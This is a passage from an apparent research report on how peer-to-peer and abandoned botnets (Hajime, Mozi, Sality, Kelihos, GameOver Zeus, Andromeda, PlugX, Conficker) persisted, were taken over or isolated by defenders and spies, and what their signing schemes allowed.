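Researchers disagree about whether Hajime later gained the ability to survive a restart. Herwig and colleagues found that a March 2018 update added this ability for one type of processor, used in 74% of the devices they measured. Böck and colleagues write that Hajime has no such mechanism and relies on reinfection. The two groups may have studied different versions. Researchers can't resolve this by measuring how long infections last, because a Hajime bot generates a new identity every time it starts. A device that restarts with Hajime still on it therefore looks the same from outside as one that has been reinfected.

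### Whether Hajime needed its author

From late January to the end of May 2018, Herwig and colleagues searched the directory for Hajime bots every 16 minutes and connected to the ones they found. They identified each bot by the key it generated at startup, which is more reliable than an internet address. At first they found about 40,000 bots at any one time, but the set of bots online kept changing. In four months they collected more than 10.5 million keys, and the typical bot kept its key for only about five hours.

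Hajime's author released no updates between 30 October 2017 and 17 March 2018. Herwig and colleagues measured the botnet during the last seven weeks of that gap, and its size stayed about the same, which is evidence that Hajime could maintain itself. 360 Netlab had seen the number of bots fall during a two-week break in July 2017 and rise when updates resumed. That might suggest that Hajime depended on its author, but the later gap is better evidence because it was much longer.

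Updates could make Hajime much larger, however. On 24 March 2018, its author added a way to infect MikroTik routers. The number of bots rose from about 43,000 late that night to 93,000 a day later. By the end of May, it had fallen back to around 42,000.

Böck and colleagues found no sign of updates after 2018. Their daily estimates of how many Hajime bots were active at once averaged 14,303 between July 2022 and February 2023. If this is comparable with the 2018 figure, Hajime lost about two-thirds of its bots in four and a half years, or about half every three years. Owners replacing old devices could be enough to explain such a slow decline.

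Hajime could therefore spread without direction, but every bot still checked each day for a new signed file and would run the instructions in it. The author did not have to keep a server running or know where the bots were. Anyone with the signing key could take control of the botnet by publishing a file in the public directory, even if no new file had appeared for years.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling whether the keyholder has changed. On 29 August 2017, 360 Netlab captured a Hajime file with a valid signature but without the author's usual message. The file listed software for ordinary PCs, which Hajime had never infected, and most of the programs it named could not be found on the network. 360 Netlab thought the author was probably planning to expand, but it could not rule out that someone else had obtained the key.

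### Mozi after the arrests

Mozi's operators were more conventional criminals. They used the botnet to flood targets with traffic and later tried to make money from cryptocurrency mining. Between October 2019 and June 2020, Mozi produced nearly 90% of the traffic from connected devices that IBM's researchers observed. Total traffic from botnets of connected devices also rose steeply. In *A new botnet attack just mozied into town*, McMillen, Gao and DeBeck took this to mean that Mozi had added to its competitors' activity rather than replaced it.

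According to The Record's *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China*, 360 Netlab put Mozi's peak at 160,000 infected devices a day, in September 2020. The company estimated that the botnet had infected more than 1.5 million devices in all, 830,000 of them in China.

Before the arrests, Mozi's authors had partly reversed its decentralised design. Orders took a long time to reach every bot, so a newer version let the operators name a control server in their instructions, and the bots then took attack orders directly from that server. 360 Netlab noted that this would also let Mozi's authors rent the botnet to other groups. A customer could have used the server without having the signing key, and the authors could have ended the rental by sending the bots new instructions.

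In 2021, 360 Netlab announced that it had helped police take Mozi's authors into custody. The Chinese authorities published no names or details. 360 Netlab's later post *P2P Botnets* mentions only one author, so it is unclear how many people had access to the key or whether police had caught them all.

360 Netlab expected updates to Mozi to stop and the botnet to shrink slowly. Daniel Smith of the security company Radware told The Record that Mozi would gradually die out as devices were "rebooted, updated, or replaced". But restarting did not remove Mozi from most devices, and many owners evidently neither updated nor replaced theirs.

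Böck and colleagues studied Mozi for eight months, starting about a year after the arrests. It averaged 17,125 bots a day and lost a net average of 1.3 a day, a rate at which it would have taken decades to disappear. Nearly half the identities the researchers saw on a typical day were new, but they think most of these came from restarts rather than new infections. Still, Mozi must have infected enough new devices to make up for the ones that owners discarded or repaired.

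This is better evidence of a self-sustaining infection than any of the Mirai variants provided, because there was no operator to start new infections. We can infer little from it about how Mozi would have done if internet providers had acted against it. Nobody could disable Mozi by seizing a server, but about 80% of its bots were on ten providers' networks. On 7 December 2022 it almost vanished from one of these networks, where it had once had 4,671 bots. About 20 Hajime bots on the same network were unaffected, so Böck and colleagues suspect that the provider specifically targeted Mozi.

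### Whether Hajime and Mozi fought over devices

Griffioen and Doerr had found Mirai variants taking thousands of devices from one another. Böck and colleagues crawled Hajime and Mozi at the same time to see whether they also took devices from each other. Hajime had 10 infection routes and Mozi had 15. They shared four: guessing Telnet passwords and exploiting three router flaws. Two of the flaws work together as a single attack, so in practice the botnets shared three ways in.

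The botnets shared very few addresses. The paper's introduction puts the overlap at 0.8%. Its results section gives a daily average below 0.5%, counting an address only if both botnets appeared there within 24 hours.

Even these addresses did not necessarily belong to devices that had changed hands, since several households can share one address and providers reassign them. Böck and colleagues therefore looked at the order in which the botnets appeared. If an address showed Hajime, then Mozi, then Hajime again, they assumed that there were two infected devices behind it, since each botnet closes its devices to the other. If one botnet disappeared and the other arrived within six hours, without the two ever overlapping, they counted a possible takeover of the device. (In the terms used here, this would be an eviction or a reinfection after a restart, because neither botnet gained the power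 to command the other's bots.)

Of 16,221 addresses where both botnets had appeared, 611 (3.8%) met this test. Böck and colleagues concluded that the two did not compete for devices.

They thought 611 was probably too high, because a reassigned address can look like a captured device. But the test could also miss real cases:

- A device usually becomes available to rivals when it restarts, and it may get a new address at the same time. The two infections would then appear to be on unrelated devices.
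- Six hours is a short time to wait, given how long devices usually stayed clean between Mirai infections.
- A device that went from Hajime to Mozi and back would look like two devices sharing an address.
- Hajime may not have shut Mozi out completely. The four ports that Herwig and colleagues list as blocked do not include the web port Hajime used to attack one of the shared types of router.

So the figure of 611 is not a reliable measurement. The broader conclusion is better supported, because the botnets were largely in different places. China, Russia, India and Greece had 93% of Mozi's bots, while Hajime's were spread much more widely. The two also seem to have infected different products. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, had information on 11,444 of Hajime's addresses, and about 40% of those entries mentioned MikroTik, whose flaw Mozi could not exploit.

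Böck and colleagues speculate that operators avoid one another's infection routes to have devices to themselves. This is plausible for some Mirai variants, but the dates make it less convincing for Hajime and Mozi. Hajime received its last known update in 2018 and Mozi appeared in 2019, so only Mozi's developers could have been avoiding a rival. If that was their aim, it is odd that they included several routes Hajime already used. They may just have chosen flaws in products common in China and a few other countries, without considering Hajime.

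### The kill switch

Mozi's activity suddenly collapsed in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. The Slovak security company ESET investigated, and on 27 September it caught a command for Mozi's bots to download and install an update. The sender had transmitted the command eight times.

ESET's *Who killed Mozi?* describes the update as a kill switch. The update stopped the original malware, took its place on the device, turned off some remote access services and blocked several ports. Like Mozi, it ran again after the device restarted. ESET's Ivan Bešina told Dark Reading in *Somebody Just Killed the Mozi Botnet* that it was a "stripped down" version of Mozi without the networking functions. A device that installed it could no longer spread Mozi or receive orders, but the firewall rules stayed in place to keep other malware out.

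ESET gives two reasons for thinking that the sender had inherited or kept control of the real Mozi. The message was signed with the correct private keys, and the kill switch shared a lot of code with the original malware. The shared code makes it less likely that someone had stolen the keys, since a thief would probably have needed the source code as well. A rival criminal would also have had little reason to send the kill switch, because it left the sender with nothing to use or sell and made the devices harder to infect again.

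ESET suggests that Mozi was shut down either by its creators or by Chinese law enforcement, which might have enlisted the creators or forced them to help. Police who had arrested the creators could also have found the keys and source code on their computers, so the technical evidence fits both candidates equally well. The shutdown started in India and moved to China a week later, which looks deliberate and perhaps like a trial run, but either candidate could have wanted one. The headline of SecurityWeek's *Mozi Botnet Likely Killed by Its Creators* is more definite than the evidence supports, although the article adds that the authorities may have forced the creators to act.

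The message that ESET caught cannot have caused the collapse in August, because it arrived on 27 September. ESET's first record of the server that supplied the update is also too late, from 20 September. But ESET found two versions of the order, and the later one contained the earlier. An earlier message of the same kind is the most likely explanation for the August collapse.

Someone still had the keys to Mozi and used them to command its bots after the botnet had looked abandoned for two years. During that time, its operators were apparently in custody, researchers saw no updates, and the bots spread by themselves. Hajime's author has been silent for longer and could also still control that botnet.

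### What the kill switch missed

The daily number of Mozi-infected hosts that Mohammed and colleagues found in 2025 was still about three-quarters of Böck and colleagues' count from before the kill switch, although ESET and Dark Reading had described the botnet as dead in November 2023. China and India were still among the ten countries with the most infections.

Either the kill switch missed more devices than ESET realised, or Mozi grew back, or both. The kill switch may have missed devices because bots that installed it lost the networking functions they normally used to pass instructions to one another, so any bot the sender did not reach directly might never have received it. Mohammed and colleagues saw five sets of instructions still circulating in 2025, and none contained the kill switch.

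The survivors could also infect new devices without anyone's help. In September 2025, the number of addresses spreading Mozi from one Pakistani provider's network rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues think someone may have connected a batch of old, vulnerable devices there. During their study they found 165,989 addresses offering copies of Mozi's malware, compared with seven for an ordinary botnet they also tracked.

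A small number of long-lasting bots helped hold the Mozi network together. Mozi's bots keep a contact on their peer lists as long as it responds, so the most reliable devices end up on many lists. Just 83 bots stayed active throughout the researchers' crawl of several months, and 71% of the other bots had listed at least one of them. Defenders might do disproportionate damage to the network by cleaning or disconnecting these devices, though nobody has tested this.

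Someone may have updated Mozi after the arrests, because the flaw its bots tried to exploit most often in 2025 has a catalogue number from 2022. But flaws sometimes enter the catalogue long after criminals start using them, and Böck and colleagues saw no updates during their eight months of crawling. Mohammed and colleagues found five versions of the malware in circulation and no new ones. The bots were still trying to report to a statistics page that appeared to be offline.

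In 2024, reports linked Mozi to another botnet, Androxgh0st. That could mean Androxgh0st's operators had copied some of Mozi's code or methods, which anyone with a sample of the malware can do. Commanding Mozi's existing bots would require the signing keys. The absence of new instructions in 2025 makes it less likely that Androxgh0st's operators had the keys, but doesn't rule it out.

The main estimates of how many bots each network had are below. The researchers counted in different ways, so only large differences mean much.

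| Period | Hajime | Mozi | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | about 40,000 at a time | not yet active | Herwig and colleagues |
| September 2020 | no estimate | 160,000 a day at its peak | The Record |
| July 2022 to February 2023 | 14,303 a day | 17,125 a day | Böck and colleagues |
| 2025 | no estimate | 12,501 a day | Mohammed and colleagues |

It is not even certain which of the two botnets was larger in 2022. 360 Netlab tracked both from August to November that year and found Hajime larger than Mozi, while Böck and colleagues found the reverse. A crawler's position on the internet can affect the count. Böck and colleagues' count of Mozi rose noticeably in July 2022 when they added a third crawler in another location.

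## Sality and the takeover of peer-to-peer botnets

On 31 August 2026, defenders acted against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet of Windows computers, and cut more than 15,000 infected machines off from its operator, as CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes. They could do this without a signing key because Sality's bots checked who had signed an order but not the identity of the peers they connected to. Whoever sent Mozi's kill switch, by contrast, had that botnet's signing keys and could make its bots install a replacement.

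### How Sality spread without its operator

Sality first appeared in June 2003. Falliere's Symantec study *Sality* (2011) traces the name to Salavat, a Russian town mentioned in the early versions. Those versions recorded what victims typed, collected their saved passwords and emailed everything to the malware's author.

Sality spreads by attaching itself to other programs. When someone opens an infected program, Sality's code runs first, loads itself in the background and then lets the program start as usual. It then infects more programs, including those that start with Windows and those on USB sticks and shared network folders. Opening one of these programs on another computer infects that computer too. The operator doesn't have to send spam, find a new software flaw or run a loader like Mirai's.

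In 2008, the author added a peer-to-peer network to Sality. Since then, each infected file has also carried a list of up to 1,000 peers, copied from the machine that infected it, so that the new bot can join the network. The bot contacts these peers, asks them for others and gradually drops those that stop answering. A bot with an empty list stops infecting files, because its victims would have no way to reach the network.

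Sality kept infecting machines without any effort from the operator, as CrowdStrike writes, but not fast enough to replace the infections that owners removed. In November 2012 the fake peers that Rossow and colleagues had planted logged about a million addresses in 24 hours. *Sality*, a conference presentation by Kleissner (2015), gives daily totals of about 508,000 in July 2014 and 321,000 in September 2015. If the 2015 total is comparable with the 15,000 machines of August 2026, Sality lost half its bots about every two and a half years. By the definition used here, it was not a self-sustaining infection in its last decade. Address counts tend to exaggerate the number of machines, so the real decline may have been slower.

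Reported sizes for Sality vary widely, partly because some reports confuse IP addresses with infected machines. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) gives Europol's figures of up to one million machines at the peak and more than 11 million IP addresses over the botnet's lifetime. Some news reports reported the 11 million addresses as 11 million devices.

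### A protocol fixed in every infected file

At the end, Sality consisted of two networks: version 3, from 2009, and version 4, from 2010. The same operator ran both, but the bots in one could not communicate with those in the other, and the two networks used different keys to verify commands.

Falliere explains that every infected file contains the public key used to check orders, so changing the key means building a new network. Version 3 differed very little from version 2, and he suggests that Sality's developers may have started again because someone had obtained version 2's private key. If so, and if that person was a rival, this would be a case of criminals capturing a peer-to-peer botnet.

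Most botnet operators can improve their malware by sending the bots a new version. Sality's operator could install new programs on the bots, but the old Sality would remain in all the files it had infected and run again when someone opened one. According to CrowdStrike, an updated Sality would also have had to compete with the old one for the same files, which would have split the botnet instead of upgrading it.

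Version 4 of Sality fixed a serious flaw in version 3, but the operator could not move the existing bots to it. Two years after version 4's release, Rossow and colleagues logged 95,809 addresses on it in a day and 912,090 on version 3. Version 3 was still the larger network in 2015.

### What the operator earned

Sality itself could only install other programs, so the operator could switch to a different business whenever it paid better. Over the years these programs sent spam, relayed other people's traffic, stole passwords and broke into internet telephone accounts. From about 2018 the main one was EggJagger, which replaces cryptocurrency addresses that a victim copies with the operator's, so a victim who pastes the address without checking it sends the money to the operator.

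CrowdStrike estimates that EggJagger stole at least 12.1 million roubles, or about $150,000, which is less than $20,000 a year. The operator left some of the coins unspent, and their value rose to about 147 million roubles ($1.35 million) in January 2025. Neither figure includes income from Sality's other programs.

Sality had also not been abandoned, because its operator was still sending commands. In February 2022, a day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the bots received a program that flooded a Ukrainian forum where people were discussing the attack on Kharkiv. In September 2023, they received one that targeted a Russian cryptocurrency exchange. The operator uploaded that program seconds after building it, and CrowdStrike suspects the motive was a personal grievance.

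### Joining without commanding

A Sality bot accepted any machine as a peer if that machine was reachable from the internet and answered correctly. A stricter test would have been hard to design. The bot could have required new machines to prove that they were infected, but anything a real bot uses as proof has to be in the malware, where researchers can find and copy it.

Orders are easier to protect because only the operator needs to create them, so the private key never has to be in the malware. Someone who takes a bot apart therefore learns enough to impersonate a bot but not the operator.

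This means that without the key, an outsider who joins a peer-to-peer botnet can isolate its bots with false contacts but can't install software on them. Defenders can therefore stop the botnet, but they can't order its bots to remove the malware, and a rival can't use it. The same restriction protected Conficker, whose bots ran only signed updates.

Sality's author made bots harder to isolate by having each one score its contacts. A contact gained a point for a correct answer and lost one for a bad answer or none. Bots recommended only contacts with positive scores, one at a time, and new contacts could not push out well-scored ones. Rossow and colleagues earned good scores for their fake peers by following the protocol strictly, but struggled to remove genuine ones. They found a flaw that let them spoil even well-scored entries, but only on bots they could contact directly, which excluded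 those behind firewalls. They concluded that Sality was extremely resilient.

### The gap in version 3

Signing gave version 3 only partial protection. The bots used the peer-to-peer network to share a signed list of web addresses, then downloaded and ran the program at each address. Falliere found that they checked the signature on the list but not on the programs. Anyone who gained control of a listed address could put their own program there, and he named a "competing hacker group" as one possibility. The programs were encrypted, but every copy of Sality contained the key. Version 4 fixed this by checking the programs as well.

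Kleissner found that many of the listed addresses were on websites the operator had broken into, and that some of the domain names had since expired. He warned in December 2015 that anyone could still send programs to Sality's bots by registering an expired name. Researchers were already using some of the domains as sinkholes, which accounted for 80% of the infected addresses his monitoring service saw on one day that September.

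Falliere thought an intruder could take control of the whole botnet this way, but the control would probably have been brief. The operator could sign a new list without the captured address, and bots asked their peers for newer lists every 40 minutes. An expired address from an old list would reach only the bots that had missed later lists. The intruder could have infected a great many computers at once, but would have needed to act quickly. Unless the intruder's malware removed Sality, the operator could still have installed something else on the same machines.

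The weakness was public knowledge by March 2012, when someone calling themselves Law Abiding Citizen wrote to Full Disclosure, a public security mailing list, and mockingly asked that nobody take Sality down. The poster wrote that it was "easy to seize control of version three", as quoted in a reply by Jason Hellenthal (2012). iTnews' *DIY satirical Sality takedown posted to Full Disclosure* reports that the poster also uploaded code and suggested using the weakness to distribute a removal tool. If anyone tried, they had little success, since version 3 still had about 251,000 addresses in September 2015.

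### The operation of 31 August 2026

In The Next Web's *CrowdStrike and the FBI are dismantling Sality after 23 years* (2026), Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike calls the operation the most complex botnet takeover the company has ever done. In this report's terms, it was an isolation. Werner had also worked on Rossow and colleagues' study 13 years earlier.

CrowdStrike began with the super peers, the reachable machines that carried the network's traffic. It used the bots' regular checks on their contacts to invalidate the genuine entries in their peer lists, then added its own sinkholes. Most of the other bots were behind routers or firewalls, so CrowdStrike waited until they contacted a sinkhole to clear their lists. Rossow and colleagues had found no method for this last step.

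Cutting the connections between bots would not have stopped them from downloading programs from the last list they had received. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that American agencies had seized Sality-linked domains, while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others. These seizures may have kept out rivals as well as the operator. If version 3's bots still ran unsigned programs, anyone who later gained control of an address on their last list could have used it to install programs on them. CrowdStrike says both networks used their keys to verify "payload signatures", but does not say whether version 3 checked signatures on the programs or only on the lists.

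*Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's view that the malware operation cannot recover. This is probably right, because Sality has no backup channel, and a bot behind a firewall can't be reached from outside once it has lost all its genuine contacts. An old infected file could still create a new bot, but that bot would start with old contacts, many of which would be clean or isolated by now.

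The operator still has some options. The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* notes that police announced no arrests and that CrowdStrike places the group behind Sality in Bashkortostan, the Russian region that includes Salavat. The operator presumably still has both private keys. Any bot that escaped would accept new peers from the operator as readily as it would have accepted a sinkhole. Rossow and colleagues also warned that programs Sality had already installed might give its operator another way back in, so defenders needed to check those first.

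Isolation did not remove anything from the infected computers either, and CrowdStrike says the malware that Sality had already installed is still active. EggJagger may therefore still be diverting payments to the operator, since it doesn't seem to need new orders to replace a copied address. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that tracks infections, is working with internet providers to notify the computers' owners.

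### Storm, Waledac and Kelihos

Storm, which appeared in January 2007, did not use digital signatures, so outsiders could isolate its bots and command them. The bots calculated a series of numbers from the time and looked up their orders under those numbers in a shared directory, much as Hajime's bots later did. According to Rossow and colleagues, Holz and colleagues worked out the calculation and placed their own peers close to the right numbers, which kept bots from finding the operator's servers. A demonstration at a conference in Berlin in December 2008 showed that anyone could run programs on Storm's bots.

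CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies a Russian spammer, Pyotr Levashov, as the main person behind Storm and two later botnets, Waledac and Kelihos. Waledac's orders, like Storm's, were unsigned. It appeared in the same month as the Berlin demonstration, too soon to benefit from it. Defenders had dismantled Waledac by late 2010, when Kelihos replaced it. Kelihos signed its orders from the start. Levashov may have learned from what had happened to his earlier botnets, but none of these accounts gives his reason for the change.

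The signatures stopped outsiders from commanding Kelihos, but outsiders could still isolate it fairly easily. Its bots preferred the peers they had heard about most recently, and an outsider could replace a reachable bot's whole peer list at once. The false entries then spread from bot to bot. If none of a bot's peers answered, it would try a backup address, so the researchers had to keep their sinkholes running.

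Defenders isolated about 40,000 Kelihos bots in September 2011. By March 2012 they were isolating a second version with more than 118,000 bots, according to *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012).

Levashov then rebuilt again. CrowdStrike says each new Kelihos was more robust than the last, but that is hard to reconcile with Rossow and colleagues' finding that the third version used effectively the same protocol and was vulnerable to the same attack. Levashov may not have needed a sturdier design as long as he could buy new bots to replace the ones he lost. Stone-Gross found that Kelihos was spreading through pay-per-install programs, in which criminals pay others to put malware on computers.

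The fifth version lasted from the summer of 2013 until 2017. CrowdStrike then helped to isolate its bots by much the same method as in 2011, but this time police also arrested Levashov, who had rebuilt the botnet. The sinkhole soon recorded 50,541 infections.

### GameOver Zeus

GameOver Zeus was harder to keep isolated. In 2013 Rossow and colleagues showed that they could replace entries in its peer lists, but only slowly, because the bots blocked any address that contacted them too often. A bot that received no update for seven days tried a set of built-in addresses and then some of the 1,000 domain names it could calculate each week. The operator could register one of these names and use it to supply a fresh peer list. Rossow and colleagues concluded that isolation would be temporary unless defenders also closed these backup routes.

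The operation that began on 30 May 2014 dealt with this problem. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes how defenders worked out the future domain names and redirected them to sinkholes, spread a controlled peer list through the network, and took the operator's own servers offline so that he could not respond in the first few hours. Signatures on parts of the protocol still prevented outsiders from issuing new commands, and the bots stayed infected, as with Sality.

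CrowdStrike said the operation had quarantined more than two million machines and called this a minimum. That is surprisingly high compared with the roughly 140,000 bot identities that Rossow and colleagues counted in a day in late 2012. The botnet may have grown, and a count over several days includes machines that are only sometimes online. But CrowdStrike also mentions researchers' monitoring tools and false traffic that others were injecting into the network, so some of the two million may not have been real infections, even though the company tried to remove duplicates.

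US prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, the Zeus author known as Slavik. CrowdStrike published its account of the operation five days after it began, too early to judge whether he would rebuild the botnet. Kelihos, whose operator was still free, had returned within months of its first takedown.

### Why rivals may have left these botnets alone

None of these accounts describes one criminal group taking over another's peer-to-peer botnet. CrowdStrike mentions unexplained attacks on GameOver Zeus before the 2014 operation, but does not indicate that the attackers were rivals trying to command it. Such a takeover may have gone unreported. Mirai variants and cryptocurrency miners commonly evicted their rivals, which raises the question of why similar contests are so hard to find among peer-to-peer botnets.

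Command signing is the obvious explanation for Kelihos, GameOver Zeus and version 4 of Sality, but it doesn't explain Storm, Waledac or Miner, which signed nothing. Miner was a Bitcoin-mining botnet with about 38,000 reachable machines that lasted from August 2011 to March 2012. Version 3 of Sality is an even better test because it was one of the largest peer-to-peer botnets of its time and its weakness was public for years.

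The effort required explains only part of this. Werner's remark about complexity concerned isolating every bot in two networks, which a thief would have had no reason to do. Exploiting version 3 required only one useful address and knowledge of how Sality downloaded programs, which Falliere had published. Commanding Storm or Waledac took more work, because an intruder first had to reverse-engineer the malware and learn its protocol.

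An intruder might also have faced attacks from Sality's operator. Four floods of traffic hit Kleissner's monitoring service between November 2014 and June 2015, the largest at 120 gigabits per second. He suspected the operator because a computer known to be infected with Sality took part. That is weak evidence, since a neglected computer can have several kinds of malware and most of the traffic came from other sources. If he was right, though, the operator was willing to attack people who held Sality's old addresses.

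A secret hijacking is harder to rule out. Sality's bots were always downloading new programs, so a rival's program could have passed for one of the operator's. Falliere thought that the programs he saw came from Sality's own authors because the programs shared code with Sality, but his study ends in 2011. A rival who used the gap once and then left would have been especially hard to notice.

Criminals also had easier ways to get bots. Levashov sold the use of Kelihos, including for delivering other people's malware. Rossow and colleagues list pay-per-install among the uses of Sality, ZeroAccess, Zeus and Miner. A criminal who wanted software on thousands of computers could pay an operator to install it, without having to study the botnet or fight over it afterwards. New infections were plentiful too. GameOver Zeus was gaining up to 25,000 a day in late 2012. At that rate, it could replace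 all the bots seen in a single day in less than a week.

This is probably the best explanation for why nobody is known to have seized version 3, but the evidence is circumstantial. These accounts don't give the price of an installation or any criminal's reasons for leaving Sality alone. The price would also have mattered less in 2012, when Sality had around a million addresses a day, than in 2026, when a rival would have had little to gain. Even if the botnet had never been larger than its final 15,000 machines, EggJagger's known thefts would come to only about $1.25 per machine per year.

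## Malware whose control addresses were abandoned

Some of the addresses that Sality's older bots relied on expired while its operator was still sending orders. Other operators abandoned their botnets, but the machines they had infected kept contacting an address that nobody was using. Anyone can take over such an address, but whether they can command the machines depends on what the malware checks.

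| Malware | What a newcomer needed to command it | Who is known to have got it |
|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | An expired domain name | Suspected Russian spies |
| PlugX worm | One internet address | A French security company, then police |
| Conficker | A route to the bots and the creators' signing key | Nobody except the creators |
| Web shells | An expired domain, and for many shells a way past the password too | Researchers, who sent no commands |

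### A USB stick in Ukraine

Criminals used Andromeda mainly to install other malware. According to SecurityWeek, it dates from 2011 and its botnet was disrupted in December 2017. Old copies kept spreading on USB sticks afterward, because an infected computer can still infect any clean stick plugged into it.

In December 2021 someone at a Ukrainian organisation plugged in a USB stick carrying several kinds of old malware and double-clicked what looked like a folder. This installed a version of Andromeda from 2013 or earlier. The security company Mandiant found that several of this version's control domains had expired or belonged to researchers running sinkholes. On 19 January 2022 somebody registered one of the expired domains. The Ukrainian computer was already infected and requesting instructions, so the new owner didn't have to break into it.

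Little happened for more than seven months. On 6 September the computer received Kopiluwak, a small program that lists a machine's network connections, shared folders, disks and running programs. Two days later the intruders installed a backdoor called QuietCanary and began collecting documents about 15 minutes later. They seem to have taken only files from 2021 onwards. MITRE's *C0026* (2023) dates the campaign from August 2022, which leaves out most of those seven months.

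Mandiant found that at least three Andromeda domains had been re-registered, and suspects Turla, a Russian spying group, of doing it. Mandiant had tracked Kopiluwak as a Turla tool since 2017, but it noted some differences from Turla's usual methods. Google, which owns Mandiant, has since attributed this kind of activity to Turla more firmly. *STOCKSTAY Another Day* (Jones, 2026) lists the hijacking of old criminal botnets among Turla's methods and notes that the US government has linked the group to Russia's Federal Security Service. Turla has also broken into other groups' operations that were still active.

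A new owner of the domain could evidently pass any check that Andromeda's bots made. Turla, if it was Turla, needed the domain and enough knowledge of the malware to answer its requests. Neither was hard to get, because researchers had been analyzing the malware for a decade.

### Why the new owner used so few machines

TechRadar's *Russia hacker group hijacks USB attacks by other criminals* reports that the three domains gave access to hundreds of infected computers. Mandiant saw only one of those computers receive Turla's tools. A spy gains nothing from a computer that holds no secrets, whereas a criminal mining cryptocurrency would have had good reason to use them all, since each would have added a little income.

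Most of the infected machines were probably of no interest to Russian intelligence. Andromeda had spread indiscriminately through shared USB sticks. Mandiant was still finding it in many industries, but saw suspected Turla tools only in Ukraine.

Each installation also increased the risk of discovery. An old criminal infection attracts little attention, and security staff with many alerts may leave it until later. Kopiluwak was much more conspicuous because researchers already associated it with Turla, and according to TechRadar it gave the group away. Mandiant's John Hultquist said the approach let the group choose which targets were "worth your time and your exposure". The control servers also stayed online for only a few days at a time, with weeks offline in between, which gave defenders less to find.

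Mandiant saw an intruder mistype a command and send it again, which suggests that someone was searching the computer by hand. Searching hundreds of machines this way would have taken a lot of staff, and the group could still search the others later if it kept the domains.

The group was less careful once it had chosen a target. It downloaded and ran the same copy of Kopiluwak seven times in three days, although the program would have collected the same kinds of information each time. Mandiant suggests the reason may have been haste, less concern about secrecy, operational problems or automated tools.

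The single victim is also a minimum. Mandiant can see only some networks, and other organisations may have received the tools without anyone noticing.

### A worm's address for $7

PlugX is a program for controlling computers remotely that Chinese state-linked groups have used for more than 15 years. In 2020 the group Mustang Panda released a version that spreads on USB drives. According to court documents described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, the Chinese government paid the group to develop the version of PlugX that US authorities later removed.

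Someone who opens an infected drive sees only a shortcut with the drive's name, because the worm has moved their files into a hidden folder. Clicking the shortcut shows the files as usual but also installs the worm on the computer. The worm then checks every 30 seconds for other drives to infect. It also copies certain files from the computer onto the drive, apparently to get documents out of networks that have no internet connection.

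The operators could not control where people took the drives. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes a new variant that appeared in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and had reached Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria by early 2023. SecurityWeek reports that the French security company Sekoia thinks the operators abandoned one control server because the worm had infected too many machines for them to manage. Sekoia's explanation is a guess, but it fits an operation meant for spying. Mustang Panda would have had to sort through many thousands of machines, while Turla had only hundreds to choose from.

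The samples that Szappanos described all contacted a single numerical internet address. Hosting companies rent out such addresses, so a new customer can get one that a previous customer gave up. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that Sekoia checked the address on 21 September 2023, found no machine responding, and obtained it for $7. Infected computers were soon sending it about 1,000 requests a second. Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record.

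Over six months, requests came from more than 2.5 million IP addresses in over 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on a typical day. The daily figure is a better guide to the botnet's size because infected computers change addresses and the worm doesn't assign them identifying numbers.

SecurityWeek also reports that the worm was still spreading at an average of 20,000 infections a day. If these were all new machines and the total stayed near 100,000, the average infection would last only five days. That is very short for malware that restarts with the computer and that most victims don't know they have, so many of the 20,000 were probably old infections at new IP addresses. The worm could certainly still spread, but these figures don't show how fast.

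Sekoia could have commanded the infected machines as soon as it had the address. PlugX encrypts its messages but does not sign them. One part of the encryption key is in every copy of the malware, where researchers can read it, and the control server supplies the other. The server could make a computer delete the worm with a single response, and the same response would work on every infected computer.

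This was a takeover by the definition used here, even though Sekoia gave the bots no orders at first. Aimé and Meslay warn in their conference abstract that anyone able to intercept the traffic on its way to the server could also command the bots. They knew of three other control addresses for the worm but not who held them. One appeared to be running a program that imitates internet services, a kind of tool malware researchers often use.

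### The PlugX clean-ups

Removing the worm raised a legal problem, because Sekoia would have been changing software on other people's computers in more than 170 countries. It offered its data to national authorities and left each of them to decide. Sekoia also had two technical options, neither of which could finish the job:

- The worm's own self-delete command removes it from the computer but leaves it on any USB drives. The next person to open one of those drives can start the infection again.
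- A purpose-built program can also clean a drive and put its files back where they were, but only if the drive is plugged in at the time. This means rearranging the owner's files, which is much more intrusive.

Computers without an internet connection would not receive either one.

French police had taken control of the infrastructure by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. Sekoia built a website where participating countries could select networks or addresses to clean. When a computer at one of those addresses made contact, the sinkhole sent it the removal instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 were interested in removing them remotely, and ten did so, mostly with the self-delete command.

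The campaign sent 59,475 sets of instructions to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Some addresses may have been shared by several infected computers, and some computers may have been reinfected with the worm from a drive. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine warrants starting in August 2024 and deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks before the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

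Even if the two totals don't overlap, they add up to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the addresses that had been contacting Sekoia each day. The comparison is rough because many machines can share one address, but most of the infections were evidently in places where nobody ordered a clean-up. The authorities kept the control address away from anyone who might have used it to install something worse, and keeping it will matter as long as infected drives remain in circulation.

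### Conficker without its creators

Registering one of the Conficker worm's daily domain names would not have been enough to command its bots, which ran only signed programs. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, omits this check when it describes the worm as designed to become a botnet commanded by whoever registers those domains.

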